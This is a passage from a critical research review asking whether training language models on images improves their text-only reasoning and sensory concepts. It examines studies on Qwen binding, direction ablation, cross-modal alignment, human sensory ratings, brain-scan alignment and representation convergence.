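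This gain can't be explained by the model having seen the things the words refer to. If such a gain can appear without any pictures of the world, a gain from page images is weak evidence for grounding until someone shows that it shrinks when the photographs and diagrams are removed. However, *See the Text* tested extra training of a finished model with 3 billion parameters, and the result might differ if plain text were rendered as images for a whole pretraining run.

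## Language models before and after visual training

Experiments that train models from scratch control the data well, but their models are small compared with the ones people use. For larger models, most of the evidence comes from comparing a language model with a version of it that also accepts images. Laboratories often release both versions, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the two nearly always differ in more than their access to images.

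### GPT-4's exams with and without pictures

An early and well-known case is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 takes images and text and answers in text. OpenAI tested it on exams written for people, including the Uniform Bar Exam for American lawyers and the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. It listed separate scores for GPT-4 and "GPT-4 (no vision)". Some of the questions were in the training data, so OpenAI also estimated each score without them. The table shows the bar exam and the nine tests on which the two versions differed.

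| Exam | All questions, no vision | All questions, vision | Unseen questions, no vision | Unseen questions, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (of 400) | 298 | 298 | 298 | 298 |
| GRE Quantitative (of 170) | 157 | 163 | 161 | 165 |
| GRE Verbal (of 170) | 166 | 169 | 165 | 169 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 161 | 163 | 167 | 169 |
| SAT Math (of 800) | 700 | 710 | 690 | 700 |
| Chemistry olympiad, local round (of 60) | 38 | 36 | 38 | 36 |
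| AP Microeconomics (of 5) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AP US History (of 5) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| AMC 10 mathematics (of 150) | 36 | 30 | 38 | 31 |
| AMC 12 mathematics (of 150) | 48 | 60 | 50 | 62 |

The largest gain outside the AMC contests was in GRE Quantitative, where GPT-4 scored 157 without vision and 163 with it (about the 62nd and 80th percentiles of test-takers). The scores were identical on 25 of the 34 tests, including the bar exam. OpenAI wrote that vision had "relatively little effect" on most exams.

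The six-point GRE gap between the versions with and without vision represents six questions. OpenAI converted accuracy on 40 questions to the GRE scale by multiplying it by 40 and adding 130, so 157 means 27 right answers and 163 means 33. The gap shrinks to four points on the unseen questions. GRE Verbal, a test of reading and vocabulary where pictures should matter little, also has a gap of three or four points. The model wrote each explanation with some randomness and OpenAI ran each held-out exam once, so a few points could easily be luck. The method also differed between the two versions. With vision, software took the answer letter from the model's explanation, while without vision the model chose the letter in an extra step. OpenAI attributed this inconsistency to a coding mistake and thought it mattered little.

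The AP Microeconomics gap disappears on unseen questions. The AP US History gap remains, but it is one grade, and the estimate uses only the 27% of questions that did not appear in the training data. The AMC gaps are in opposite directions. They equal one question on the AMC 10 and two on the AMC 12, since both tests have 25 questions worth six points each.

A more basic problem is that "no vision" could mean a separate network that never trained on images or the finished GPT-4 with the images withheld. OpenAI explains that for text models it replaced each picture in a multiple-choice question with the word IMAGE and a meaningless filename, but does not say which kind of model it used for the "no vision" exams. Two details suggest that it withheld the images from GPT-4. OpenAI says the bar exam scores are identical because the exam had no pictures or previously seen questions, but two separately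 trained networks would rarely tie so exactly. It also replaced the pictures in free-response questions with written descriptions, ran those questions once and used the answers for both conditions.

If the same network took the exams with and without vision, the table measures how much it helps to see the diagram in an exam question, not whether learning from images improves reasoning in words. GPT-4 without vision did far better than the older GPT-3.5, which scored 147 in GRE Quantitative and 213 on the bar exam. That improvement can't be attributed to training on text alone, because the network may have trained on images before the exam. OpenAI withheld the training method, the data and the model's size, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

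### Finding a fact in a long text

Researchers can test Alibaba's Qwen models more directly, because Alibaba has published text-only and vision-language versions across several generations. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, compared three such pairs on questions without images. In the easier test, the model reads up to 400 statements about who lives in which city, then has to say where one of the people lives. In the harder one, it also reads who likes which food, and the question names only a food, so the model must first find the person who likes it and then that person's city. The answers are all in the text, and general knowledge doesn't help.

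The vision-language versions did better in nearly every comparison, and their lead was wider on the harder test. On the easier test, Qwen3-VL still scored about 98% with 400 statements. Buzeta and colleagues also report that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, against 62.6% for Qwen3-8B. A 13-point gain on a text task from visual training would be surprising, and stronger evidence than grounding theorists have usually had. But Alibaba changed much more than visual training between the two releases, so Buzeta and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model small enough to control.

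### Eight shapes and then more than eight

Their model is a 12-layer Transformer trained on only one puzzle. For example, the context might contain a blue star and a yellow cross, and a second list might assign the cross to item 1 and the star to item 2. When asked which item goes with blue, the model should answer item 2, which it can work out only by identifying the star as the blue shape. The text version replaces the words with arbitrary labels such as "color0113" and "shape0055", so the model can't use anything it might have learned about real colours.

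The model was trained on puzzles with two to eight objects and reached perfect accuracy on new puzzles of that size. When Buzeta and colleagues tested it on out-of-distribution puzzles, which had more than eight objects, its average accuracy fell to 37.2%.

They then continued training on the same puzzle, with coloured shapes drawn on a white background in place of the first list. An image encoder already trained by other researchers turned each drawing into vectors. Training then returned to text, first with 20% image puzzles mixed in and later with text alone. No training puzzle had more than eight objects. On longer text puzzles, the model now averaged 69.5%, almost double its earlier score.

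Buzeta and colleagues attribute the gain to a change in binding, their term for how the model links a colour to an item. The text-trained model used a shortcut they call positional binding. It stored that blue was in the first slot of the list and, separately, that the star was in the first slot, then picked the item whose slot number matched. It never stored the fact that the star was blue. This works well for up to eight slots but breaks down in longer lists because the model has never had to count that far.

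The model that trained on images instead used symbolic binding, which doesn't depend on the length of the list. It copied the colour into its internal vector for the shape, so that "blue" and "star" were stored together, and then searched by content.

To tell the two methods apart, Buzeta and colleagues ran the model on pairs of puzzles in which an object's slot had changed but the facts about it could stay the same. They then copied internal vectors from one run into the other. An answer that followed the slot indicated positional binding, and one that followed the content indicated symbolic binding. They also blocked individual attention links to see which ones the model needed. The symbolic method searched by either colour or shape, depending on the image encoder and the random starting values.

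Pictures discourage the shortcut of matching by position because a star in a drawing can be anywhere on the canvas, and its location is unrelated to the item paired with it. In a list, each pair has a fixed place in the order. Training on images therefore pushes the model towards matching by content, and it still does this when given text again.

### How much of the gain came from the pictures

Each image becomes up to 196 tokens in this experiment, so image training exposes the model to much longer inputs. That alone might help with longer lists. Buzeta and colleagues tested this by inserting 100 filler tokens between each pair of text objects and preventing the model from attending to them. Without any pictures, the filler raised accuracy on longer puzzles from 37.2% to 57.5%. In the image-trained model, it raised accuracy from 69.5% to 83.6%.

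The training recipe in the paper's appendix makes the headline comparison less impressive. The image-trained model started from a text model that had already trained with filler and then practised an extra text exercise, naming the shape that goes with a colour and the reverse. The right baseline is therefore closer to 57.5% than to the plain text model's 37.2%, and the gain from 57.5% is 12 points instead of 32. The standard errors are 6.8 points for the filler model and 3.3 for the image-trained one. If the runs were independent, the 12-point difference would have a standard error of about 7.6, which makes it suggestive but not firm. They weren't fully independent, because the 11 image runs started from only four text models.

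The comparison between 57.5% and 83.6% is better, because both models finished with filler training and the difference is 26 points. But the image-trained model also went through extra stages of text training. None of the four models in the main comparison went through all those stages without the pictures, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the extra text training.

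Even if the drawings did cause the improvement, they helped, according to Buzeta and colleagues, because they have no fixed reading order. Text that scatters facts unpredictably might bring the same benefit, and the filler experiment is a mild version of this. Grounding theorists make a different claim, that pictures supply meaning which words lack. The model saw drawings of only 13 shapes in 8 colours, but the final text puzzles used 216 shapes and 216 colours, and it did better on long lists that had to include labels it had never seen drawn. In Harnad's account, ungrounded words can inherit meaning when grounded words define them, but nothing defined these labels. The model seems to have learned a better search procedure from the drawings and applied it to all the labels, drawn or not.

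Such a gain is still real, and it is more general than spatial knowledge because many tasks require a model to track which property belongs to which thing. It fits Bisk and colleagues' prediction that perception should improve scores on existing text benchmarks, though for a different reason from the one they gave. They expected video to supply information that writers leave out, but the text of this puzzle already contains everything needed to solve it.

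The full-size Qwen models show the same tendency, but more weakly. Buzeta and colleagues calculated the ratio of symbolic to positional binding at the layer where their interventions had the most effect. Visual training raised it from 1.383 to 1.499 in Qwen 2, from 1.218 to 1.282 in Qwen 2.5 and from 1.819 to 2.463 in Qwen 3. The text-only models differ from one another by about as much. Text-only Qwen 3 has a higher ratio than the visually trained Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, so changes in text training between generations moved the ratio further than visual training did in the two older pairs.

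### Removing the direction between text and images

Retrieval puzzles don't show whether a model uses anything visual when it reasons about space in words. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in ten multimodal models using ablation, which means they removed part of the models' internal activity and checked which abilities got worse.

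The vector that a Transformer holds for a token at a given layer is the token's hidden state, h. Zhang and colleagues averaged these vectors over text tokens and over image tokens, and took the direction that leads from one average to the other:

v = (μ_text − μ_visual) / ‖μ_text − μ_visual‖

The denominator is the length of the difference, so v has length 1 and records only a direction. While the model answered a question, they changed each hidden state as follows:

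h ← h − α(h·v)v

The product h·v measures how far the hidden state extends along v. With α = 1, the formula removes that component and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the hidden state were (3, 4) and v were (1, 0), h·v would be 3 and the result would be (0, 4). A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, so the formula removes one direction among thousands.

All the questions were text-only. The main spatial test was a navigation task from BIG-Bench Hard, in which the model reads a list of steps and turns and says whether the walker ends up back at the start. The comparison task was to evaluate Boolean expressions, which are chains of true, false, and, or and not. In Chameleon-7B, a Meta model trained on text and image tokens together, removing the direction at a single layer cut navigation accuracy by 27.6 points and raised Boolean accuracy by 5.6 points.

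Removing any direction might damage a model, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the removal with 101 random directions, and none matched the effect. They also scaled 20 random directions so that each removed as much of the hidden state as the real one did, and none had nearly as large an effect. Removing the real direction at layer 5 of 32 did the most harm, and removing it at layer 20 did none. When they removed it across the first eight layers and tested all 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, performance fell most on navigation and on tracking three shuffled objects.

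### How solid the navigation result is

Chameleon-7B was already bad at navigation before the intervention, scoring 42% on a yes-or-no task where guessing would be expected to score 50%. Afterwards it scored 14.4%. A score that far below chance can't come from confusion about directions alone, so the model must have systematically favoured the wrong answer or failed to give a usable one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on such tasks partly reflects shifts in which answers the model tends to give. On another yes-or-no task, a logic puzzle about who is lying, removing the direction raised Chameleon's score by 24.7 points, but they note that the model had often given no answer before.

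Their better evidence comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, which they tested on four-option text questions about how a scene looks from someone else's position. Removing the direction lowered accuracy from 59.3% to 27.3% on an easy set and from 68.7% to 26.0% on a hard one. Guessing would give 25%. The model still gave complete answers almost every time, so accuracy fell because the answers were wrong, not missing. Random directions changed these scores by at most 4 points.

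The Qwen results also don't fit a clean split between spatial and logical tasks. Removing the direction barely changed navigation accuracy in Qwen3-VL-8B. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it lowered accuracy by 13 points under one set-up and raised it by 39 under another. Removal also hurt Qwen3-VL-8B on a task with no spatial content, tracking each object's colour through a series of repaintings. With 12 repaintings, accuracy dropped from 96% to 44%. The 32-billion version fell from 100% to 29% on recalling colours and materials from a written description. Zhang and colleagues prefer "vision-shaped" to "spatial" for this reason, but tracking a long series of repaintings doesn't sound especially visual. The direction may support a more general ability to keep track of changing facts.

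Zhang and colleagues also examined BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which can both draw and interpret pictures and use a separate stream of image tokens for each job. In both models, the direction that selectively hurt spatial tasks came from the drawing stream. In BAGEL, it lowered scores on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on the comparison tasks, while the direction from the interpreting stream had no such effect. This result fits the view that a system learns about the world by predicting how it looks. However, the same intervention also lowered BAGEL's scores on non-spatial tasks, by 53.6 points on grade-school word problems and 25.2 on a logic benchmark. Zhang and colleagues say that only controlled training could show whether drawing causes the difference.

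### What the text-only backbones already had

If visual training created this dependence, a comparable language model trained without images should lack it. Zhang and colleagues removed Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only Meta model. Its navigation score fell by only 2.0 points, and no task score changed by more than 3.3. Removing the direction from the same early layers in Chameleon lowered its navigation score by 27.2 points. They conclude that visual training introduced the dependence in Chameleon.

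That conclusion is shaky because Meta trained Chameleon from scratch rather than from LLaMA-7B. Two networks that start from different random values represent information differently, even if they have learned the same thing, so a direction that matters in one usually has no special role in the other. When Zhang and colleagues moved directions between other unrelated models, they saw no selective effect. LLaMA might rely on a spatial direction of its own that differs from Chameleon's.

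The Qwen comparison avoids the problem because Alibaba builds the vision-language versions on the text models, so the internal arrangement largely carries over. The result was different here. Zhang and colleagues took the direction from Qwen2.5-VL and removed it from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, whose score fell 18.5 points more on the spatial task than on the comparison task. Removing Qwen3-VL-8B's direction lowered the spatial score by about 34 points more than the comparison score in the text-only Qwen3-8B, and by 30 points more in Qwen3-VL-8B itself. Qwen3-8B also lost around 5 points on everything, while Qwen3-VL-8B's comparison scores held steady.

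So a language model that had never processed an image already relied on the direction. Zhang and colleagues say that visual training "amplifies and purifies" an existing structure, and the cleaner separation in Qwen3-VL gives this claim some support, but the selective damage was no larger in that comparison. Qwen2.5-7B is stronger evidence because Alibaba has documented that its pretraining was text-only, whereas it has not fully published what went into Qwen3's. Lupyan and colleagues' view that language already carries much of the structure of the world predicts roughly this result, while a strict reading of Harnad does not.

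### Relying on a structure and reasoning better with it

Even where visual training did introduce the dependence, the experiment does not show that the model reasons better as a result. Ablation tests whether a model needs something it currently uses. Without visual training, the model might have learned a different method from text that worked equally well.

To show an improvement, researchers would have to compare accuracy on the same spatial questions before and after visual training, with everything else held constant. Zhang and colleagues instead measured accuracy before and after removal. They state that their interventions test necessity and that the results do not show whether a model builds anything like an inner picture.

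Zhang and colleagues tried strengthening the direction, which might help if more vision-shaped structure made for better spatial reasoning. In Chameleon-7B, this lowered navigation accuracy by 15 to 37 points. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the largest gain was 3.3 points, on a task about coloured objects, and at the most sensitive layer the change was indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that the model already uses the direction about as fully as it can. That could be right, but crude amplification often damages networks, so a failure to help is only weak evidence.

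Emu3, another of the ten models, encoded useful spatial information but didn't manage to use it. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Emu3's hidden states to predict whether the walker in the navigation task finishes ahead of or behind the start. The classifier was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. But Emu3 answered only 12% to 18% of the navigation questions correctly.

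The study shows only that some multimodal models process text-only questions about viewpoint and position through an internal direction that also separates words from pictures. This agrees with the gains on mazes and maps that Wu and colleagues found in training from scratch, and it suggests where in the network such gains could arise.

### Training a language model to agree with a vision model

Most vision-language models learn directly from images, which often leaves their language performance unchanged or worse. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models* and note that engineers usually freeze the language model for fear of degrading it. They argue that vision should help if engineers integrate it properly, because a model trained only on text lacks direct grounding in the physical world.

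Their method never feeds an image to the language model. It needs a separate vision model, already trained, and a collection of images with matching text. The text goes to the language model and the image to the vision model, and each produces its own internal representation. Software then scores how well the two agree. Scores of this kind typically ask whether items that are close together in one model are close together in the other, for example whether the sentences about horses and zebras lie near each other in the same way as the pictures do. The language model goes on learning to predict the next word, but training also rewards it for a higher agreement score. In outline, it minimises

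L = L_text − λA

where L_text is the text loss, A is the agreement score and λ sets how much agreement counts. Gan and colleagues call this Cross-Modal Alignment Regularization, or CMAR.

The CMAR paper reports that the method consistently improves language models, whether applied during pretraining or to finished models, across several model families, tasks and measures of agreement. This is the most direct claim in this literature that visual structure helps a model that works only in words. It also fits Harnad's picture better than an attached image encoder does, because the structure of what things look like shapes the language model's own representations instead of arriving through a separate channel.

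If perception is what text-only models lack, visual training should produce a large improvement, not only a consistent one. As with training from scratch, the relevant comparison is the gain from spending the same computation on more text. The improvement also has to come from the vision model. CMAR adds captions, which may help a language model whether or not it has to agree with another network. Agreement might also help regardless of what the other network learned from, because training one model to imitate another is a common way to improve it. A gain would count as evidence for grounding to the extent that it exceeds both the gain from the captions alone and the gain from using a language model in place of the vision model.

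Gan and colleagues attribute earlier disappointing results to careless integration of images. They may be right, but a grounding theorist could give the same explanation for any null result. The claim is testable only if someone specifies in advance what proper integration is, and CMAR at least offers a concrete candidate.

### Why rankings of released models settle little

Researchers have reported conflicting results when comparing models that take only text with models that also take images. Buzeta and colleagues cite work on NVLM, a family of multimodal models from Nvidia, that found gains in language understanding, mathematics, coding and reasoning over the text backbone. They also cite a study of LLaVA-style models, which use late fusion, where common-sense reasoning improved but mathematical reasoning got worse in some of the models. Visual training therefore seems able to improve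 or worsen mathematical reasoning, depending on how engineers carry it out.

Pairs of models from a single developer are the fairest available comparison. Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B take only text, while their VL counterparts also take images. The VL models do clearly better on retrieval, but each has had more training than its text-only partner, including more text. The developer may also have changed the instruction tuning, the final stage in which a model learns to follow requests. Buzeta and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct using each model's default settings, so differences in how the models answer could account for part of the 13-point gap. Their scoring checked only whether the right city appeared somewhere in the output, which is lenient and could favour whichever model writes more.

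The term "text-only" is also imprecise. It describes what input a model accepts, which is usually public, but gives little information about the training data, which often isn't. A model that can't open an image file may still have learned from millions of captions, or from text that another model extracted from scanned pages. Chalmers predicted that descriptions of pictures can substitute for pictures if a model is strong enough, so a text-only model trained on many descriptions is in a sense already a test of his prediction.

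Comparisons between developers are harder to interpret, because their models differ in size, data, computing budget and amount of reinforcement learning. Any of these differences could explain why a multimodal model tops a reasoning benchmark. Most large developers have commercial reasons to add image input to their flagship models, which also get the most computation, so models with image input would tend to score higher even if images contributed nothing to reasoning.

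Leaderboards can still provide evidence on one of the four predictions, that text-only models stall well short of human level. Because this prediction rules out strong text-only models, a single one would count heavily against it, whoever built it and however much it cost. Strong multimodal models could not establish the prediction, however many there were, because rankings don't show what those models would have scored without visual training.

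## Sensory concepts compared with human judgements and brain data

Grounding theories predict that training on images will change what a language model knows about words like "crimson", "shiny" and "rough". They predict this more clearly than any gain in reasoning, because these words name experiences that a text-only model has never had. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* describes a test in which researchers compare the concepts of a text-only model with those of a model that has some grounding. If there is no measurable difference, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters for the question at hand. If there is one, human data can show which model is closer to people.

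The simplest way to measure how close a model's sensory concepts are to people's is to have both rate the same words, for example on how strongly people experience a flower through smell, and correlate the ratings. Researchers also compare which words people and models treat as similar, or record people's brain activity and eye movements during reading and test how well a model's internal activity predicts them.

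### Rating a flower by smell

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses two large collections of human ratings. The Glasgow Norms cover qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. The Lancaster Norms record how strongly people experience a word through actions of five parts of the body and through each of six senses, including interoception, the feeling of one's own body from inside, as in hunger. Xu and colleagues collected ratings of about 4,400 words from GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which trained on text, and from GPT-4 and Gemini, which they took to have trained on images as well.

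At first, the models replied that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each word. The test therefore measures a model's knowledge of human experience.

For each quality, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as two people agreed with each other. Across the four models, they found no evidence that the model fell short in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensory qualities, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily movement. They also compared words on several qualities at once, since pasta and roses both smell strongly but pasta is more like noodles. The models again agreed with people most on the non-sensory qualities. OpenAI's models did worst on movement, while Google's did about equally badly on the senses and movement.

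Xu and colleagues then asked whether visual training narrowed the gap. They measured how closely each of the 18 qualities is related to vision in human ratings; imageability is closely related and taste hardly at all. As grounding theories would predict, GPT-4 improved more over GPT-3.5 on the qualities closer to vision. This closeness explained about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

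The comparison is weak, though, and Xu and colleagues call it a pilot. GPT-4 was a stronger model than GPT-3.5 in most respects, so images are only one of many possible causes of its improvement. It also improved on senses that images don't supply. Its shortfall on taste was 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 2.79 for GPT-3.5. Gemini was also trained on images, yet it fell short of human agreement on all six senses. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text, performed comparably to GPT-4. They read this as support for their conclusion that language models struggle with sensory features, but it also suggests that GPT-4 didn't need images to do as well as it did.

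Some of the shortfall may come from how models use the rating scale. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that further training on a sample of the human ratings substantially improves a model's sensory ratings. This training gives the model examples of how people answer but no new sensory input. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the Xu study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) accept that vision enriches a model's concepts but ask how much sensory experience language already contains. If it contains a great deal, comparing "language" with "language plus vision" is partly comparing two sources of the same information.

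### Thirty models answer questions about the senses

Ratings show whether a model knows that people smell flowers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could use such knowledge in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. They gave 30 models two text-only tasks with more than 1,700 questions in total. The models included several pairs in which the vision-language model (VLM) was built from the text-only one.

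The first task has 349 sets of three words, such as "dry", "waterless" and "wet", covering the five external senses and interoception. A model gets a set right if its internal vectors place the first word closer to its synonym than to its opposite, so guessing would give 50%. Most models scored between 50% and 72%, and the VLMs did about as well as their text-only counterparts or worse. BERT, an older text-only model, scored highest overall, at 72.2%. The models often put "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", which suggests that shared spelling and contexts influenced the vectors more than taste did.

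Nearly every model scored lower on visual words than on non-visual ones. CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, was an exception. It had the highest score on visual words, 75.4%, but only 65.1% on non-visual words.

The second task has 1,400 multiple-choice questions on sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. One asks which fruit has the roughest skin, and another which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn anticlockwise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the four pairs that Yang and colleagues compared.

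| Text-only model | Visual questions, text-only | Visual questions, VLM | Other senses, text-only | Other senses, VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 32.6 | 35.3 | 52.4 | 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.4 | 35.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 39.9 | 41.7 | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 52.8 | 54.5 | 86.3 | 87.5 |

Visual training raised scores by 2.3 points overall. The average gain was about 2.7 points on visual questions and 1.4 on the rest. That difference is in the direction grounding theories predict, but the gains are small compared with the gap between the models and people. Seven graduate students, who each answered part of the test, scored 85.2% on visual questions and 88% on the others. The Qwen2-7B comparison pairs a base model with an instruction-tuned VLM. Compared with the instruction-tuned Qwen2-7B, the VLM scored 5.9 points higher on visual questions and 3.6 lower on the rest.

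The results for the other senses are harder for grounding theories to explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.6% and GPT-4o 91.0% on questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, slightly above the students, even though neither model has ever touched or tasted anything. Both models accept images, but they scored only 60.0% and 59.5% on the visual questions.

This is partly because the two groups of questions differ in more than the sense involved. Many of the visual questions involve folding a rectangle, cutting a 3 in half or working out where the elbows go when the hands are behind the back, so they test mental manipulation as much as knowledge of appearance. When Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini further on questions from their own test, its score rose from 58% to 79%, but it still averaged only 67% on geometry, symbols and body positions, compared with 91% for people.

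The models described so far date from 2024 or earlier. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) covers 21 newer and older models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a rating task with 14 qualities, including colour, taste and emotion, the best model's average correlation with human ratings was 0.76. Disagreement between people limits the achievable correlation to about 0.89. Larger models did better.

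Chlapanis and colleagues found a much wider gap when they asked for whatever came to mind about abstract words such as "justice". People tend to mention feelings and inner states, while the models gave more verbal associations. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and compared how often each category came up for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, against a ceiling above 0.9, and larger models were not reliably better. The models resembled one another more than they resembled people, although several of them had visual training. So a model can encode how people experience a word without using that information unless prompted for it. The missing material was mostly emotion, which photographs seem poorly suited to teaching.

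### Reading in a brain scanner

Ratings and quizzes depend on what a model writes, but researchers can also compare its internal activity with a reader's brain activity. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, used functional MRI and eye-tracking recordings of 52 English speakers who read 148 sentences from five science and technology articles. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

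The researchers gave the same sentences, without images, to three pairs of models: Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-LLM and DeepSeek-VL, and Mistral and Idefics2. For each pair of words in a sentence, they extracted the model's attention from the later word to the earlier one. Readers produce comparable data when their eyes jump back to an earlier word, often to reread or resolve an ambiguity. The researchers then trained a statistical model on four articles to predict readers' backward jumps and brain responses from the attention values, and tested it on a fifth.

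Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL predicted the backward jumps slightly better than their text-only counterparts. Idefics2 predicted them no better than Mistral, the language model it was built on. The developers of Idefics2 had made only limited adjustments to Mistral, and the model's internal activity had stayed closer to Mistral's.

The VLMs had no advantage in predicting responses across the brain as a whole. The difference within each pair was between −0.0006 and 0.0014, on a scale derived from the correlation between predicted and actual brain responses. Wu, Ma and colleagues had chosen 0.01 as the largest difference they would treat as negligible, so this is evidence that the models were practically equal, not just a failure to find a difference.

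They then checked whether the result depended on the sentence. Using the Lancaster ratings, they gave each sentence a visual strength V, the average vision rating of its main words, and fitted

D = α + βV + γL

Here D is the VLM's advantage over the text-only model in predicting the brain response to that sentence, L corrects for the sentence's length, and β measures how much the advantage grows as the sentence becomes more visual. β was positive for the Qwen2 and DeepSeek pairs. The regions involved appeared to be mainly the side of the temporal lobe and the angular gyrus, which help combine meaning from different senses.

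The VLMs' advantage was larger on more visual sentences, as grounding theories predict, but the effect was small. Visual strength accounted for 2.0% of the variation between sentences in the Qwen2 pair and 2.8% in the DeepSeek pair, and the slope was not statistically significant in a smaller Qwen2 pair. Since the average advantage over all sentences was about zero, the VLMs were probably a little worse on the least visual ones. Wu, Ma and colleagues note that the VLMs had trained on between 225 billion and 1.4 trillion additional tokens, including text, so the study can't establish whether pictures produced the difference.

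### Whether text and vision models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that large networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. If separate training on words and on images does lead to similar internal representations, visual training would have little to add.

Their measure scores the agreement between a vision model that receives images and a language model that receives their captions. For item i, the researchers list its k nearest neighbours in each model, N_a(i) and N_b(i), and calculate the average overlap:

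alignment = (1/n) × Σ |N_a(i) ∩ N_b(i)| / k

An item scores 1 if both models give it the same neighbours and 0 if the two sets of neighbours don't overlap. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and 10 neighbours per item, and found that alignment rose with model size.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that this test is too easy. With only 1,024 items, the closest match available for a car is often just another vehicle, so the models can agree even if they organise cars quite differently. With millions of items, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, and the language model's a car of the same make. In their test, alignment was 0.135 with 1,024 items, meaning the models shared between one and two neighbours out of ten, and it fell to 0.008 with 15 million. Alignment between models trained on the same kind of data held up as the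 collection grew. They also found that alignment rises with stronger language models but levels off in recent ones. They conclude that text and vision models share broad categories but not fine detail.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests whether the shared structure affects what models do. For each word, the researchers found the direction in a model's hidden state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly maps these directions from a language model to a vision model, including for words left out of the fitting. When the researchers rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to one region of an image inside a VLM, the VLM changed its report of what was in that region. This is stronger evidence than neighbour overlap because the intervention changes the output.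 It doesn't contradict Koepke and colleagues, since most words name fairly broad categories.

A text-only model may also hold more visual structure than a quick measurement reveals. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), two of whom also worked on the original hypothesis, had Qwen3 language models continue image captions. They compared each model's average internal state as it wrote with that of a vision model processing the picture. Telling the language model to "see" the caption made the two more similar, while telling it to "hear" the caption moved it towards an audio model instead.

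One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried rice dish. Without the instruction, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's neighbours included a species of lizard in Sri Lanka. When told to see it, the model described rice, omelette and toppings, and the neighbours became other foods. Adding random visual words to the captions lowered the overlap, so the description had to fit the scene. However, Wang and colleagues used a test set of about a thousand items, so Koepke and colleagues' objection also applies to their scores.

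### What people born blind know about colour

People blind from birth learn about colour mostly from what others say, which makes them the closest human parallel to a text-only model. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that people arrange colours in a circle, and that they can reason about what causes an object's colour. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind and sighted adults judge the similarity of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically.

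Blind and sighted people differ in the details of what they know about colour. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who became blind early in life also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of artefacts whose colour serves no purpose. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which blind participants found it much harder than sighted participants to sort animals by colour. People rarely say what colour a hippo is, but they often talk about why a stop sign is red. This resembles the reporting bias that Bisk and colleagues described, and the coarse agreement between text and vision models.

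Brain scans suggest that blind people's visual concepts are also not purely abstract. In blind adults, "rainbow" produces a different response from "freedom" and from "rain", which they can feel and hear. Such studies show that language can transmit much of the structure of a sense to someone who lacks it. But blind people can use touch, hearing and movement to understand what others tell them, so the studies don't show that language could do this for someone with no senses at all.

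### Why better sensory concepts need not bring better reasoning

Suppose visual training gave a model sensory ratings that matched people's perfectly. The ratings would reflect that people experience lemons mainly through taste and sight, but a proof, program or logic puzzle about lemons rarely depends on that. Most reasoning problems state the relevant facts, and the model has to work out what follows by keeping track of those facts and applying the right steps in order, which a richer concept of "lemon" doesn't help it do.

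The same studies contain evidence that one of the two abilities can improve without the other. Wang and colleagues had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone. Telling it to imagine seeing the picture raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1%, but did not help in the categories that the benchmark classes as reasoning, such as numerical calculation. In Chlapanis and colleagues' free-association task, the abstract concepts of stronger general-purpose models were no more human-like than those of weaker ones.

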